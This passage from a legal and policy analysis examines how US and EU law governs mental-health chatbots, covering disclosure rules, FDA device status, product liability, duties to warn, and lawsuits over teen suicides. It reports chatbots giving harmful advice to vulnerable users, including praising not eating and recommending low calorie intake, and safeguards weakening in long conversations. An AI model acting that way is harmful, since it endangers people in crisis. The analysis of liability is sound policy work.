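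Utah also offers suppliers a legal defence against some claims if they file a written safety policy and follow it. The policy must state the chatbot's abilities and limitations and describe how the supplier tests it, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. It must also describe how the supplier makes sure that users understand the limitations. A conscientious supplier that had never tested the chatbot with people in crisis might well tell users so. But the policy is voluntary, and the law doesn't specify that a gap in testing counts as a limitation.

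Illinois relies mainly on a ban. Its law exempts self-help and educational material that does not claim to offer therapy, which gives makers a reason to describe their chatbots as self-help or education. California's AB 489 is a narrower ban on false credentials. It forbids developers to state or imply that a licensed health professional provides an AI system's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The ban is aimed at chatbots like the one on Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counsellor.

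General consumer law may cover more than the chatbot laws. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers by leaving out an important fact. If the company advertised its chatbot as "tested for safety with eating disorders" after testing it on only 50 computer-written requests, the omission could make the advertisement deceptive. The FTC would have a harder case if the company made no claim about safety. The FTC also has little power over genuine charities, so it could more easily pursue the company than the charity whose name users see.

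Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the July amendments did not roll back these transparency rules. Like most of the American notices, this disclosure may only tell users of an openly advertised chatbot what they already know.

### Patients who use a medical device

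In the United States, a chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency judges intent by what the maker says and how it designs and distributes the product. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping technique for the day.

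The company could describe the same chatbot in three ways:

| Description | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Helps you feel better about food" | Wellness software, which the FDA does not review |
| "Helps prevent eating disorders" | A device on a plain reading of the definition, though the FDA might consider it low-risk and not enforce its rules |
| "Treats bulimia" | A device that needs the FDA's authorisation before sale |

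The middle description is close to Tessa's original purpose. A scripted programme of conversations on body image may well have been low-risk, but a chatbot that generates its own advice for people who are already ill is riskier, even if its maker keeps the old description.

The FDA has authorised digital devices for eating disorders, but none uses generative AI. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page published by an app developer, Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for any mental-health condition among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026. The company will therefore have to test its chatbot in a clinical study before calling it a treatment. The FDA's rule on unforeseeable risks will then apply, and the company will have a duty to mention those risks.

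On 6 November 2025 the FDA's outside advisers on digital health considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. According to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted its label to give its limitations of use, the source of its study data and how the maker had shown that it worked. They also wanted the maker's statistics to account for false negatives, which would include crises that the chatbot missed. Such a label would let a careful reader work out some of what the maker had not tested, but the summary doesn't mention a separate list of untested dangers.

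None of this advice is binding. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. Comments were due by 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds.

The main dispute at the advisers' meeting was over the line between wellness software and medical devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, arguing that the two categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, replied in effect that existing rules deal with the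 main risks of low-risk wellness products. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them.

The later audit of Ash gives both Zuckerman and Hull some support. Ash is officially a wellness product, but its users disclosed suicidal thoughts and self-harm to it, as Zuckerman would expect. However, the audit found few cases in which Ash gave no crisis resources. The audit supports Hull less on disclosure, because users can know that a chatbot isn't a doctor without knowing how well anyone has tested it.

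Stricter review can also make it harder for patients to sue. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the advisers that companies might use the FDA's authorisation as a defence when someone is harmed. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the most demanding kind of FDA approval blocks many claims under state law. The less demanding route that most devices take generally doesn't block such claims.

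The company's easiest course is to call the chatbot a wellness service, pay for the trial with its own money and launch in a state with no chatbot law. An adult with an eating disorder who opens it on the charity's website is legally a consumer, not a research subject or patient, and has only general protection against deception. On the ethical argument, the maker owes this person the most disclosure, but no rule expressly entitles them to know that the safety layer has passed only 50 tests or that it may fail in ways nobody has thought of.

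### Injured people in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product, which had long been disputed. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a relapse of an eating disorder could count.

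When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the needs of the people it is meant for and how people can be expected to use it. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so. This could matter a great deal to a company that sells a guard model or safety layer as a separate product.

The directive does not require companies to publish what they have tested. Once an injured person has shown a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which might include its test records. The user could then learn about the 50 requests, but only after the harm has occurred and a lawsuit has begun.

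According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer also cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect, so companies have less reason to write warnings merely to protect themselves from liability. The charity itself may not be liable, since the directive covers commercial supply. Commercial supply includes products that a company gives away in the course of its business.

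The company's best argument may be the defence for undiscoverable defects. It escapes liability if it can prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while it was still under the company's control. Since a chatbot's maker can usually update it at any time, the company would have to keep up with new research after launch.

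In 1997, in a case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was normal in its industry. A failure mode may therefore be discoverable even if it is unlisted. For example, no company could claim in 2026 that the danger of a chatbot praising a user for not eating was undiscoverable, because Tessa's designers published such an exchange in January 2022.

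An English case of 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, went further. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but had no test for it. The High Court held that the defence was not available because the danger was known, even though nobody could find it in a particular bag. English judgments do not bind courts in the EU, but the case interpreted the same European rule.

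That reasoning would be severe for chatbot makers. Developers know that language models sometimes produce harmful replies, even if nobody can predict which conversation will trigger one. The defence will almost never succeed if a court defines the defect as "sometimes gives harmful advice", but it might if the court defines it as "misreads a private code of colours". How broadly a failure is defined also determines whether it counts as a new failure mode, but in court a great deal of money may depend on the definition.

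### Should undiscoverable defects be a defence?

The best argument for the defence is that liability cannot make a company avoid a danger that nobody could have found. It can only make the company pay or decide not to sell the product. Insurers also find it hard to price a risk that no one can describe, and a small firm might give up on a useful chatbot where a large one could afford the risk. Users would then lose the chatbot's benefits.

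In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), an asbestos case, the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let manufacturers argue that the danger had been unknowable. The court reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, while injured workers cannot, and that liability for unknown dangers gives companies a reason to invest in finding them. It added that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have known decades earlier. The decision drew heavy criticism, and two years later the same court largely limited it to the circumstances of that case.

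For chatbots, the argument about investment is the strongest of these. How much science can discover about a chatbot's failures depends partly on how much its makers spend looking for them and how much they publish or share with outsiders. A defence based on the state of knowledge therefore rewards an industry that collectively knows little. The rule that only accessible knowledge counts makes this worse, because a failure that one company has found and kept secret may still count as undiscoverable for its competitors.

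The argument about insurance is also weaker for prototypes than for finished products, because a maker that launches early has chosen to expose users to the failures it has missed. This is a reason to deny the defence to makers who offer prototypes to vulnerable people, while keeping it for products that have passed the expected tests. The directive leaves some room for this, since member states may exclude the defence for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. Under the old rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether.

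Even where the defence remains, better methods of finding failures will make it harder to use. If a hazard analysis or a few hundred conversations with simulated users would have exposed a failure, a company will find it hard to prove that nobody could have discovered it.

### Duties to warn in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, which often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*. Under its third edition, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the seller did not give them. Sellers must also do reasonable testing before they sell, and the law treats them as knowing what such testing would have revealed. In California, manufacturers must warn of dangers they knew about or could have known from the scientific knowledge of the time.

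The duty to warn therefore mostly excludes unforeseeable risks. A user could argue that the company should have foreseen the general danger of unknown failures and warned of it, but would also have to show that the warning would have changed what happened. A court may doubt that one vague sentence would have stopped someone from using the chatbot, although a frank account of the 50 tests might have.

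The *Restatement* also describes a duty to warn after sale, which many states recognise in some form. A seller has this duty when a reasonable person in its position would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know of the risk.
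3. It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the cost.

Courts developed these conditions for goods such as machines, which makers often lose track of. A chatbot's maker, by contrast, can show a message to every returning user within hours and at almost no cost, even if it doesn't know their names. When a developer discovers that its chatbot has been giving dangerous diet advice, the conditions therefore favour telling earlier users as well as repairing the fault, because some may still be following the advice. But the duty begins only when the developer knows or should know of the risk, and a developer that reads few conversations may learn of it late.

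These duties apply only if a chatbot is a product, a question American courts have just begun to decide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including a claim that the company had failed to warn of the dangers. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the ruling remains an early decision by one trial judge that other courts need not follow.

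The distinction between design and ideas could be hard to apply to the eating-disorder chatbot. A missing output check is plainly a design issue. A sentence recommending 1,200 calories a day looks more like expression, but the user would complain that the design failed to block it.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April claimed failure to warn, defective design and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that the boy had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the family sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Under California's rule, an important question is whether OpenAI knew this, or could have known it, while the boy was still using ChatGPT.

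A right to compensation is also worth only as much as the defendant can pay. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble with its revenue. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors. A small firm with an untested prototype could run out of money even sooner, and its users, who would have had no warning, would have little prospect of compensation.
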